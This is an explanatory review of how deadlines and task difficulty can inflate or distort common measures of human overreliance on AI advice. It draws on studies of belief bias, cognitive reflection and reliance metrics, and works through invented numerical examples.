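# Time pressure and task difficulty as confounds in measuring overreliance on AI

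## What overreliance means and why a deadline can imitate it

Overreliance on AI means accepting AI output that is wrong, or that one had good reason to check. In 1997 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley sorted failures in the use of automation into misuse (relying on a machine too much) and disuse (ignoring one that works). Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) still start from that distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Researchers mostly measure overreliance by giving people an AI system that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they accept the wrong answers. But deadlines and hard tasks make people careless with or without AI, so a high count can come from haste.

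A person has fifteen minutes to summarise a 700-word science article with a chatbot's help. According to the article, sneezing flushes out particulates, but the chatbot's summary has "cells" instead. The person skims the summary, finds it plausible, pastes it into the report and submits it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set this task in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They planted eleven such falsehoods in the chatbot's instructions and scored overreliance as the share that remained in the final summary. They concede that the time limit may have produced some of the behaviour they measured.

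Perhaps the person let the false sentence through because they believed that the chatbot's summaries are accurate and saw no reason to check. Or they may have known that chatbots make mistakes but accepted the risk because they expected that comparing every sentence with the article would take most of the fifteen minutes. This is efficient acceptance, which means accepting an answer unchecked because the expected benefit of checking doesn't justify the time and effort. Or the chatbot may have hardly mattered, and the person was in a hurry or bored and would have copied the same sentence from a classmate's notes.

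Of these explanations, only misplaced confidence is a mistake about AI. But the submitted summary looks the same in every case, and the behaviour that led to it is mostly the same too, because all of these people skim. Observing shallow processing (reading, reasoning or checking with little effort, whatever the cause) therefore doesn't show why someone did it. The explanations differ in what would have changed the outcome. A warning about the chatbot's error rate would make the overconfident person look again, but it would do little for the person in a hurry, who might have caught the error with another ten minutes. Someone who took the risk on purpose would have checked if the summary had been going into a leaflet for patients. Real people mix these motives, which makes the explanations harder to tell apart.

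### Reliance, trust and time pressure

Reliance means using an AI system's output in one's own answer or work, which is a behavior an observer can record. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022; XAI is short for explainable AI) adopts Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust as, roughly, the attitude that an agent will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. The paper describes two experiments that set out to measure trust. One counted how often people followed a machine's verdict on whether a hotel review was genuine, and found that explanations raised this measure. The other gave people a questionnaire about a university admissions algorithm, and found that explaining the algorithm made no difference. The results may not conflict, since only the questionnaire measured an attitude.

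The distinction between trust and reliance matters when people work under a deadline. Scharowski and colleagues list workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task among the factors besides trust that drive reliance, and Ibrahim and colleagues add the wish to save time. People can rely heavily on a system they distrust. One student interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) knew that AI makes mistakes, liked being able to ask it things without being judged, and admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should." A rise in reliance under a deadline is therefore not by itself evidence that trust has risen, let alone that the trust is mistaken.

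Time pressure is the sense of having too little time for a task. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) points out that it can come from an explicit deadline or from unspoken expectations. A time limit is the amount of time allowed, and the same limit can create strong pressure on one task and none on another. Experimenters create time pressure in different ways. Zhi and colleagues gave people either ten or thirty minutes to write an essay. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) used a sixty-second countdown beside each logic puzzle. The countdown turned orange, then red, and continued into negative numbers, but people could keep working after it reached zero.

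Task difficulty is how much knowledge or effort it takes to get a right answer without help. Swaroop and colleagues varied it by making some puzzles require more steps while looking much like the easy ones. Difficulty is separate from the time and effort it takes to check an answer. A good summary takes a while to write, but a reader who already suspects the word "cells" can check it in seconds. A reader who suspects nothing in particular has to compare the whole summary with the article.

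### Two definitions that disagree about the same person

"Overreliance" has two common definitions, and *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) uses both. In the abstract, people overrely when they accept a wrong suggestion from an AI. The introduction adds the condition that "the person would have made a better choice on their own".

The extra condition changes who counts as overrelying. Suppose Anna and Ben are answering a true-or-false question, and both give the wrong answer that an AI recommends. Anna would have answered correctly without the AI, and Ben would not have. Both overrelied under the acceptance definition, but only Anna did under the better-alone definition.

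Studies differ in what they count as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that count every acceptance of wrong advice and ten that look only at cases where the person's first answer and the advice disagree. The other two use a scheme with a separate label for every combination. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrow definition, in which overreliance requires a right first answer, wrong advice and a change of mind. Under this definition, researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer already matches the advice.

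Definitions of overreliance disagree about people who accept wrong AI advice but would have got the answer wrong anyway. A deadline adds to this group, because some people who would have answered correctly with more time now get the answer wrong on their own. The number of people who accept wrong advice can therefore rise even if the AI's influence stays the same.

Neither definition asks whether following the AI was a sensible policy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build their own definition around that question. They define a person's reliance level as

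$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}],$$

the probability that the final answer *a* is the AI's answer, given that the AI's answer and the person's own answer differ. A person overrelies when this level is higher than that of a rational decision-maker with the same information.

The definitions can give opposite results, as an invented example shows. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of two-way questions and the person on 60%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 44% of the questions, and the AI is right in 73% of those disagreements (0.32 out of 0.44). If nothing in the question shows who is right, the best policy is to side with the AI every time. Someone who does so does not overrely at all by the standard of Guo and colleagues. But they accept all of the wrong advice, which is the maximum overreliance under the acceptance definition. They also give up a right answer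 of their own on 12% of the questions, which counts as overreliance under the better-alone definition.

### The basic experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment. People work through a series of tasks with advice from an AI system, and the experimenters measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept. The experimenters plant the errors themselves, which lets them control how often the advice is wrong, and in what way. Buçinca and colleagues, for example, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient held the most carbohydrate and what to replace it with. Their simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most carbohydrate.

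The study also included a no-AI arm, a group that did the same tasks under the same conditions without any AI. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people working alone picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw the AI's suggestion with a simple explanation picked it only 8% of the time, and 64% of their answers repeated the AI's mistake. Haste alone cannot explain this gap, because the people without AI had the same tasks and the same reasons to hurry. But not all of the 64% can be attributed to the AI, because about half of the answers people gave alone were also wrong, and some of those may have named the same ingredient. Excess adoption is what remains after subtracting the unaided error rate, which is how often people without AI give the same wrong answer that the AI would have suggested.

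In an AI-before design, the advice appears together with the question. In an AI-after design, the person answers alone, then sees the advice and may revise. AI-after provides the first answer that the better-alone definition needs, which is why, according to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of their 22 studies use it. AI-before needs a no-AI arm for comparison, and that arm provides a comparison only for the group as a whole, not for Anna or Ben individually.

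A drawback of using AI-after to study deadlines is that it reduces the overreliance it measures. Buçinca and colleagues included it among three "cognitive forcing" designs meant to make people think before accepting a suggestion. Together, those designs raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27% on questions where the AI's advice was wrong. A person who must commit to an answer first cannot save time by skipping their own attempt, as the person with the sneezing article did. At most, they can enter an arbitrary answer to reach the advice, and the experimenter then records that answer as their unaided judgement.

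### Confound, moderator or mediator

A confound is a factor that affects the measured outcome by a route other than the one under study, so its effect can be mistaken for the one being studied. Suppose an office finds more errors in reports that staff wrote with a chatbot than in those they wrote without one. If staff use the chatbot mainly on busy days, deadlines contribute to both the chatbot use and the errors. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* defines a confounder in this way, as something linked to both the supposed cause and the result without being a step between them. Assigning the chatbot at random removes the problem, because busy and idle people then get it equally often. Random assignment doesn't help when a study gives everyone AI and the same time limit, then counts every accepted error as dependence on AI. There the deadline is a confound in a looser sense, because it adds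 careless errors to the count.

A moderator changes the size or direction of an effect. If the deadline is a moderator, people depend more on AI when they are in a hurry. Testing this requires four groups, with and without AI and with and without the deadline. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that without a deadline, 20% of people working alone give a certain wrong answer, and 30% do when an AI recommends it. Excess adoption is the difference, ten points. Under a deadline, the figures are 35% and 45%. The acceptance count has risen by half, but excess adoption is still ten points, so the deadline led to more wrong answers without making people more dependent on the AI. If the last figure were 60% instead, excess adoption would be 25 points, and the deadline would be a moderator.

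Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) made this kind of comparison using X-ray images of bags in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. Their 45 participants had either five or ten seconds per bag and, for half of the trials, a warning aid that was right 85% of the time. Accuracy was 90.4% with ten seconds and 83.7% with five. The time limit and the aid did not interact on any measure, so the shorter limit reduced accuracy without detectably increasing reliance on the aid. I would not make too much of this null result, and neither do Rieger and colleagues.

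The sample was small, and the study measured overall accuracy rather than acceptance of wrong advice. People also had little reason to depend on the aid, since they did slightly better without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%). Rieger and colleagues cite earlier studies with much harsher time limits in which people did follow an aid more closely under pressure.

*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* describes a mediator as a variable on the causal path that carries the effect along it. In an experiment, skipped checking is the obvious candidate, because the deadline leads people to check less and checking less lets the false sentence through. But the deadline can itself be the mediator. If an employer buys a chatbot, concludes that reports now take half as long, and halves the time for writing them, the shorter deadline is part of how the chatbot causes errors. An analyst who compares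 only reports with equal deadlines would then leave out a real consequence of the chatbot. Holding the deadline constant therefore makes sense when the question is how the chatbot affects a writer with a given amount of time, but it is misleading when the question is how buying the chatbot affected the office.

### What one would fix

If staff overrate the chatbot, the remedy is to correct their beliefs, and Guo and colleagues suggest showing people how accurate the AI has been on test cases. For people whose beliefs are right but who do not process what is in front of them, Guo and colleagues suggest forcing designs, better incentives or clearer displays. When the cause is the workload, people need a later deadline or fewer items, and changes to the interface can backfire. One of the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested made people wait thirty seconds for each suggestion. Someone with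 fifteen minutes for twenty items would spend ten of those minutes waiting, and would have more reason to hurry.

Making the AI more accurate or better at explaining itself may also fail to address the cause. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* raises this doubt about students who use AI because it is always available and nobody is watching. Where people were right to save the time, their judgement doesn't need correcting. An employer who still wants fewer errors can make checking quicker, for instance with a chatbot that links each sentence of its summary to its source passage, so that finding "particulates" in the original takes one click.

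## How time limits and difficulty change reasoning without AI

People make more mistakes when they hurry, even without AI, as Rieger and colleagues found with bag screeners. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy tradeoff. Swaroop and colleagues and Zhi and colleagues also had some people work without AI, but most of the evidence on hurrying without AI comes from psychologists who gave people logic problems with time limits.

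### The drift diffusion model

The drift diffusion model is the standard mathematical account of the tradeoff between speed and accuracy. It describes a choice between two answers, such as whether or not an X-ray shows a knife. A person starts undecided and collects evidence bit by bit. Each bit is unreliable (a shadow looks like a blade, then like an umbrella), so the running total wanders, but on average it drifts towards the right answer. Each answer has its own boundary, and the person stops and gives an answer when the total reaches its boundary.

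Let *v* be the drift rate, which is how fast the evidence moves towards the right answer on average. Let *s* be the amount of noise and *a* the distance between the boundaries. For a person who starts halfway between them,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-av/s^2}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{2v}\tanh\left(\frac{av}{2s^2}\right),$$

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. Decision time leaves out reading the question and pressing the key.

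Someone in a hurry settles for less evidence, which means a smaller *a*. A harder question yields weaker evidence, which means a smaller *v*. With *s* = 1 and arbitrary time units, the formulas give:

| | Drift *v* | Boundary distance *a* | Correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, no hurry | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Easy question, hurry | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Hard question, no hurry | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 0.92 |
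| Hard question, hurry | 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 0.24 |

Hurrying through the easy question cuts the time by 70% but raises the error rate from 12% to 27%. An unhurried person has the same error rate on the hard question but takes four times as long as the hurried person did on the easy one. Researchers therefore can't distinguish haste from difficulty by error counts alone, though they might be able to with response times. To reach 88% accuracy on the hard question, the person would need a boundary distance of 4 and 3.05 units of time, compared with 0.76 units for the easy question, so a time limit that is long enough for the easy question can be far too short for the hard one.

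Extra care also brings diminishing returns. On the easy question, raising *a* from 2 to 3 increases accuracy by seven points, from 88% to 95%, while lowering it from 2 to 1 reduces accuracy by fifteen points. If people are already fairly careful when left alone, hurrying them should lower their accuracy more than slowing them down raises it.

All of this assumes that the evidence favours the right answer. On a trick question, or one where the person has learned the wrong rule, *v* can be negative, and then thinking longer makes a correct answer less likely. With *v* = −1, the hurried person is right 27% of the time and the careful one 12%.

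Comparing slow answers with fast ones can also mislead. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (2024) tested how people drew inferences from causal relationships they already knew, under various deadlines. Shorter deadlines made them less accurate, as the model predicts, but within each deadline the slowest answers were the least accurate. The paper attributes this to pressure that grows as the seconds pass and outweighs the benefit of more thought. A mixture of easy and hard questions would produce the same pattern, because hard questions take longer and people get them wrong more often. Either way, someone who looked at only one deadline could conclude that thinking longer causes mistakes.

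### Belief bias

In the drift diffusion model, a hurried person thinks in the same way as anyone else but stops sooner. Dual-process theories instead distinguish two kinds of thinking, which Evans and Stanovich (2013) call Type 1 and Type 2, and a deadline may change which kind people use. Type 1 processes run on their own and don't need working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Type 2 processes depend heavily on working memory and let people reason about hypothetical situations. On this account, Type 1 supplies a default answer, which stands unless Type 2 intervenes. If intervening takes time, a deadline should leave more default answers in place.

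Psychologists have tested this mostly with belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, one argument says that all mammals can walk and whales are mammals, so whales can walk. It is valid because its conclusion follows from its premises, but many people reject it because they know that whales can't walk. Logic and belief conflict in that argument, but they agree in one that says all fruits can be eaten and hamburgers can be eaten, so hamburgers are fruit. This second argument is invalid and its conclusion is absurd, so a person who judges it only by its conclusion still correctly rejects it.

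Researchers who claim that pressure and difficulty make reasoning shallower usually cite three studies. In the first, Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) gave people syllogisms (arguments like the one about whales) with either no time limit or a ten-second limit. People with the ten-second limit showed substantially more belief bias and made substantially fewer logically correct decisions.

The second study, *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (De Neys, 2006), occupied people's working memory instead of setting a deadline. In it, 308 psychology students judged eight syllogisms, four with a conflict between logic and belief and four without. Before each syllogism, two groups saw a pattern of dots in a three-by-three grid for 850 milliseconds and had to reproduce it after answering. One group saw three dots in a row, which is easy to remember, and the other saw four scattered dots. A third group had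 no dots to remember.

The dots didn't affect performance on the problems without a conflict, but performance on the conflict problems fell as the load grew. Compared with no load, the four-dot pattern lowered performance by 13% among students with the most working memory, 16% in the middle group and 22% among those with the least, although the differences between these groups were not statistically significant. De Neys concludes that people need working memory to override a belief but not to go along with it.

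He also argues that the dots cannot merely have interfered with reading, because performance on the problems without a conflict would then have dropped too. This reasoning is weaker than it looks, because a student can reject the hamburger argument after reading only its last line. Reading the premises poorly would hardly affect the answer. A full working memory also differs from a short deadline, although someone who keeps glancing at a countdown may be affected by both.

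The evidence is also mixed on whether having more working memory protects people from belief bias. De Neys found that students with more working memory did better on conflict problems, but *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) found that people with more working memory were no less biased. This doesn't undermine the effect of the dots, because De Neys assigned those at random.

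Brisson and colleagues (2014) made syllogisms easier or harder by changing only their content. Among 191 participants, belief influenced answers more on the harder problems. The effect was larger in a second study of 73 people, which used a wider gap in difficulty. Neither study set a deadline, so difficulty alone can produce the kind of error that people usually blame on haste.

Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found much the same with syllogisms that differed in logical structure. When the structure was simple, participants accepted 11% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 6% of those with unbelievable ones. When it was complex, they accepted 60% and 41%. They accepted valid complex arguments about equally often whether the conclusion was believable (78%) or not (75%). So people were better at telling valid from invalid complex arguments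 when the conclusion was unbelievable, presumably because it made them examine the argument more carefully.

In a second experiment, time pressure removed that advantage. Evans and Curtis-Holmes found more belief bias under a deadline. These results can both hold because belief makes people readier to accept whatever sounds right and also makes them examine whatever sounds wrong. Only the examination needs much time, so a deadline can strengthen the preference for plausible conclusions while it stops people from examining implausible ones.

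### Fast answers that are already right

The dual-process explanation of these results depends on logic being slow and belief being fast, an assumption that later work has undermined. Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), who applied the drift diffusion model to conflicts between logic and belief, cite a 2009 experiment, also co-authored by Evans, in which less time did not increase belief bias. That experiment used "if … then" inferences instead of syllogisms, which may be why its result differed from the 2005 one.

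For some people, the logical answer seems to come first. Thompson and colleagues (2018) found that reasoners with high cognitive capacity favoured logic over belief whether or not they faced a strict deadline. The structure of the problem also matters. *When fast logic meets slow belief* proposes a parallel-processing view, in which people process logic and believability at the same time and the simpler task interferes with the other. With the simplest arguments tested, such as "if it rains, the street gets wet; it is raining; so the street is wet", people were more accurate when they judged whether the conclusion followed than when they judged whether it was believable.

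All of this is compatible with the distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 processing, because Evans and Stanovich define the types by their use of working memory and treat speed only as a typical feature. But experimenters cannot assume that someone who answers in ten seconds has not reasoned. A deadline mainly hurts accuracy on problems that people would have solved with another minute, and has little effect on those they solve quickly.

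### Forced haste and forced delay

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is when it covered half the lake. Many people say 24 days, but the right answer is 47, because the patch doubles on the last day. Since the arithmetic is easy, psychologists have used the test to find out whether hurrying people makes them give the tempting answer and whether slowing them down prevents it.

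Most experiments compare a hurried group with a slowed group, so they cannot show whether hurrying lowered accuracy or slowing down raised it. An online experiment in 2019 added a group who worked at their own pace. It compared 1,471 Americans under four sets of instructions, using twelve statistical reasoning problems similar in spirit to the lily pads. Those told to give the first answer that came to mind got 52.2% right, those who took as long as they liked got 58.9%, and those told to reflect deeply got 61.6%. Compared with the self-paced group, hurrying lowered accuracy by 6.7 points and deliberate reflection raised it by 2.7. The gain from reflection was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how well people knew the relevant rules. A fifty-cent bonus for a correct answer raised accuracy by about two points.

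Instructions to hurry harmed reasoning more than instructions to think hard improved it. This could be because an instruction to hurry is easier to follow. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the people who seemed not to have followed their instructions, and the difference remained.

Knowledge made a much larger difference than pace. At least a day before the main problems, the participants had answered plain questions that tested the same rules. One asked them to rank how likely it was that a car had Bluetooth speakers, that it was green, and that it was both. The rule is that both together can't be likelier than either alone. Among people working at their own pace, those who had got both plain questions on a rule right solved 68.5% of the matching problems, compared with 26.5% for those who had got both wrong. More time is of little use to someone who doesn't know the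 rule, and may only let them apply a wrong one more carefully.

Large rewards have the same limitation. Enke and colleagues (2020) offered people in Nairobi about a month's salary for correct answers. Participants took much longer, but on five of six tasks they did hardly any better. The exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the share of correct answers rose from about 35% to 48%. Most people know enough arithmetic to solve at least one of its puzzles, so extra effort could help them.

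Another online experiment, with 3,667 British residents, set actual time constraints. Participants answered five reasoning problems, three from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Time limits of five and ten seconds lowered their scores, while compulsory waits of ten and twenty seconds before answering had no detectable effect compared with no constraint. The five-second limit lowered scores even though people met it only 30% of the time and typically took seven seconds, so it mainly hurried them rather than cutting them off.

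One well-designed experiment suggests that enforced delay can help. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024), in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, gave 598 people six puzzles with a thirty-second limit, a compulsory sixty-second wait, or neither. Their regression estimates correspond to 43% correct answers without a constraint, 36% with the limit and 49% with the wait. Perhaps the earlier waits of ten or twenty seconds were too short to make anyone reconsider. The evidence for either effect is not strong, though, because both differences fall just short of statistical significance when each person's total score is compared, which avoids counting six answers from one person as six independent observations. On balance, haste reliably does harm, and the benefit of enforced delay seems to depend on its length and on what people know.

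### Which mistakes people make in a hurry

Most of the extra mistakes under the thirty-second limit were wrong answers other than the tempting ones. In the data of Bilancini and colleagues, the share of tempting answers rose only from 43% to 44%, while the share of other wrong answers rose from 14% to 20%. On the lily pad puzzle, that means few additional people said 24 days, and more gave some other wrong number. Bilancini and colleagues suggest that time pressure may mainly impair correct reasoning and lead to confused or random answers, or that the "intuitive" answers never measured intuition very well. The British experiment found more of both kinds of mistake under its much shorter limits.

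To measure overreliance on an AI that suggests 24 days, a researcher should subtract only the rate at which people give that answer without AI. The figures of Bilancini and colleagues imply that a thirty-second limit raises that rate by about one percentage point, even though accuracy falls by six or seven. Subtracting all unaided errors would therefore understate the AI's influence. The correction could be quite different with another planted error or a five-second limit.

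Time limits can also change more than how deeply people think. In *Rushing towards virtue*, Protzko and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,500 Americans to answer a questionnaire quickly or slowly. The questionnaire measured social desirability, the tendency to describe oneself in a flattering way, and people assigned to answer quickly scored higher. Protzko and colleagues suggest that many findings about fast intuition may partly reflect people trying to look good.

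In the British experiment, people who scored higher on social desirability also did slightly worse on the reasoning problems, so time pressure might instead reduce reflection first and produce answers that make people look good as a by-product. Such answers are hardly a concern in the lily pad problem, where no number of days would make someone seem more virtuous. They matter more when a task asks for opinions or moral judgements, or asks people how carefully they worked.

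### Simpler rules under time pressure

People also respond to a deadline by changing their method. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, asked people to choose among gambles. Boxes on the screen hid each payoff and probability until the person moved the cursor over them, so the researchers could see what each person looked at, for how long and in what order. With 25 seconds per choice, people mainly worked faster and became somewhat more selective. With 15 seconds, they also concentrated heavily on the most important information and compared the gambles one feature at a time instead of evaluating each gamble as a whole.

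When time is short, it can be sensible to compare options on only the most important feature. Suppose someone is choosing among four flats and cares about rent, size, noise and the journey to work, but mostly about rent. The thorough method is to score one flat on all four features, weight the scores and add them up, then move on to the next flat. If time runs out halfway, they have scored only two flats and must pick the better one, and half the time the best flat is one they never looked at. Someone who compares only the rents can look at all four flats in a quarter of the time the thorough method takes, and will often choose well.

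Payne and colleagues tested this idea with computer simulations of different decision rules. When time was limited, several simple rules were more accurate than a thorough method that ran out of time before finishing. No single rule was best in every situation. In the experiments, people's choices of method broadly followed the pattern that was efficient in the simulations.

Time limits change logical reasoning in a similar way. Given time, some people test a conclusion by searching for a counterexample, a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Others use what they know about the subject to estimate how likely the conclusion is. Under a time limit, many more people estimate. Estimating is quicker and often good enough in daily life, where likely conclusions are usually worth accepting. But it leads to errors on the problems used in most experiments on belief bias,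 which are designed so that the likely conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

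## How common reliance scores rise when nobody relies more

Researchers compute most reliance scores by comparing a person's final answer with the AI's. Hurried people make more mistakes of their own, and some happen to match the AI's, so a deadline can raise the score of someone who never looked at the advice. The size of this distortion depends largely on whether the experimenter knows what the person would have answered without the advice.

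### Agreement with wrong advice

The simplest score is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people end up giving themselves:

$$\text{agreement with wrong advice} = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \text{ is wrong}],$$

where *a* is the person's final answer and $y^{AI}$ is the AI's. An experimenter needs only those two answers and the correct one, so the score works in both AI-before and AI-after designs. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 report a score of this kind under the name of over-reliance.

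In a hypothetical experiment, people answer two-option questions with an AI's recommendation beside each one, but nobody reads the recommendations. Without a deadline, they get 80% right, whether or not the AI is right. When the AI is wrong, the only wrong option is the one it recommends, so people agree with wrong advice 20% of the time. If a deadline cuts their accuracy to 60%, agreement with wrong advice doubles to 40%, although everyone still ignores the AI. Harder questions would have the same effect without a deadline.

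A fall of that size is realistic. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites earlier research in which people matched faces with about 60% accuracy when they saw the pictures for 0.2 seconds, and with nearly 90% accuracy when they saw them for two seconds or with no time limit.

In the invented example, people also reject right advice 40% of the time instead of 20%. A researcher could conclude that the deadline made them more gullible and more stubborn. If the AI is right on 90% of the questions, the agreement fraction (the share of all answers that match the AI's) falls from 74% to 58%. Someone who looked only at that figure would conclude that the deadline had made people less willing to rely on the AI.

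Accidental agreement is also common in real experiments. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. In the group that saw no explanations, 55.5% of first answers were correct, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer, people kept their answer 72% of the time.

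These figures imply that final answers agreed with about 60% of the wrong advice, assuming that people were as accurate on the reviews the AI misjudged as on the others, and that they kept their answers when the AI agreed. About three quarters of that agreement existed before anyone saw the advice, although a 60% acceptance rate would normally be interpreted as serious overreliance.

### Subtracting the errors people make alone

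The remedy for the first example is to add a no-AI arm and subtract its unaided error rate, which leaves excess adoption:

$$\text{excess adoption} = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \text{ is wrong, AI shown}] - \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \text{ is wrong, no AI}].$$

In the example, excess adoption is 20% − 20% = 0 without the deadline and 40% − 40% = 0 with it, which is correct for people who ignored the AI.

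When a question has more than two options, accuracy alone isn't enough to calculate excess adoption. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, excess adoption could range from 13 points, if all the wrong unaided answers were the ingredient the AI suggested, to 64 points, if none were.

Excess adoption also has a ceiling of 1 − *u*, where *u* is the unaided error rate, because people who would have given the wrong answer anyway cannot add to it, even if they copy the AI. Suppose 30% of people copy the AI and the rest ignore it. Excess adoption is 24 percentage points when *u* is 20%, but 18 when *u* is 40%. A comparison across time limits has to allow for this, for example by dividing excess adoption by 1 − *u*, which gives 30% in both cases.

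Even with that adjustment, excess adoption describes only a group, because an AI-before design never records each person's unaided answer. It is also a net figure, so if a wrong suggestion misleads some people but looks odd enough that others recheck their work, the two effects partly cancel.

### Switching to the AI's answer

AI-after designs do observe a first answer, which lets researchers set aside the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The usual score is the switch fraction:

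$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{switches to the AI's answer}}{\text{trials where the first answer differed from the AI's}}.$$

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports both the switch fraction and the agreement fraction for 249 people who answered multiple-choice logic questions. Final answers matched the AI's 66.5% of the time, but people switched to the AI's answer in only 45.3% of disagreements. Assuming people kept their first answer whenever the AI agreed with it, roughly 39% of first answers already matched the advice, which is more than half of all the agreement.

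The denominator of the switch fraction is easy to get wrong. Raees and Papangelis describe the score more loosely, as the percentage of decisions people change after seeing the advice, which could be read as a percentage of all trials. A second invented example shows how the choice of denominator changes the score.

In an AI-after task with two options, the AI is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of people's. People switch to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements, however fast they work. When 80% of first answers are right, the person and the AI disagree on 26% of trials (8% where the person is right and 18% where the AI is). A deadline cuts the accuracy of first answers to 60%, which raises disagreement to 42% of trials (6% where the person is right and 36% where the AI is).

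| | First answers 80% right | First answers 60% right |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a disagreement | 26% | 42% |
| Switches, as a share of all trials | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| Switches, as a share of disagreements | 30% | 30% |
| Agreement with wrong advice | 44% | 58% |
| Agreement with all advice | 82% | 71% |
| Right first answers given up, as a share of all trials | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Switching per trial rises by more than 60% only because people disagree with the AI more often. Dividing switches by the number of disagreements removes that increase. The measure in the last row falls because hurried people have fewer correct answers to abandon. A researcher could use the same answers to report that overreliance rose, fell or stayed the same, depending on the measure.

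The switch fraction per disagreement also has a weakness, because it combines switches to right and wrong advice. In the example, the AI is right in 69% of disagreements without the deadline and 86% with it. Suppose people can partly tell good advice from bad, and switch 40% of the time when the AI is right but only 10% of the time when it is wrong. The switch fraction then rises from 31% to 36% under the deadline, although people respond to right and wrong advice as before.

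A high switch fraction may also matter less than it seems. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People followed the AI more often than was optimal, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance much more, and a switch fraction does not measure that.

### Weight of advice

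When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the AI's estimate. The weight of advice measures how far they go:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

The score is 0 for someone who keeps their first estimate and 1 for someone who adopts the AI's. Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is the only older behavioural measure that extends beyond a choice between fixed answers. It also corrects for the size of the disagreement, so someone who always moves 30% of the way to the AI's estimate scores 0.3 whether their first estimate was 10 or 100 away from it.

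People can move towards the AI's estimate by correcting themselves. Suppose a photograph shows 200 people and the AI says 200. A person has five seconds to make a first estimate and says 120. They then see the photograph again, with the AI's estimate and no time limit. They ignore the AI, count a few more rows and say 160, which gives them a weight of advice of 0.5. With more time at the start, they might have said 160 straight away, kept that estimate and scored 0.

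Second thoughts can inflate the switch fraction in the same way. In a two-option task, a person who realizes on the second screen that their first answer was wrong can only change to the other one. If the AI recommended that other answer, the experimenter records a switch to the AI. This is most likely when the deadline applies only to the first answer, because the second screen then gives people the time they lacked. Including a group that answers again without advice would show how many of these changes happen anyway.

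The weight of advice is also unstable when the first estimate is close to the AI's. A person who moves from 198 to 206 when the AI's estimate is 200 scores 4, and a person whose first estimate equals the AI's has no score. Hurried estimates are usually further off, so a deadline changes how often first estimates are this close to the AI's.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues split switching into two scores, according to who was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right, while relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong:

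$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer}}{\text{wrong first answers that met right advice}},$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers that met wrong advice}}.$$

Under this scheme, overreliance is 1 − RSR, the share of right first answers that people gave up for wrong ones, excluding cases where the first answer matched the advice. Schemmer and colleagues see a moral difference between AI advice that leads someone to abandon a right answer and advice that repeats a mistake the person would have made alone. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses the same definitions.

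In the second example, RAIR stays at 30% and RSR at 70% with or without the deadline. They also stay the same, at 40% and 90%, when people can partly tell good advice from bad. But a deadline can still affect both scores by changing what a right first answer means.

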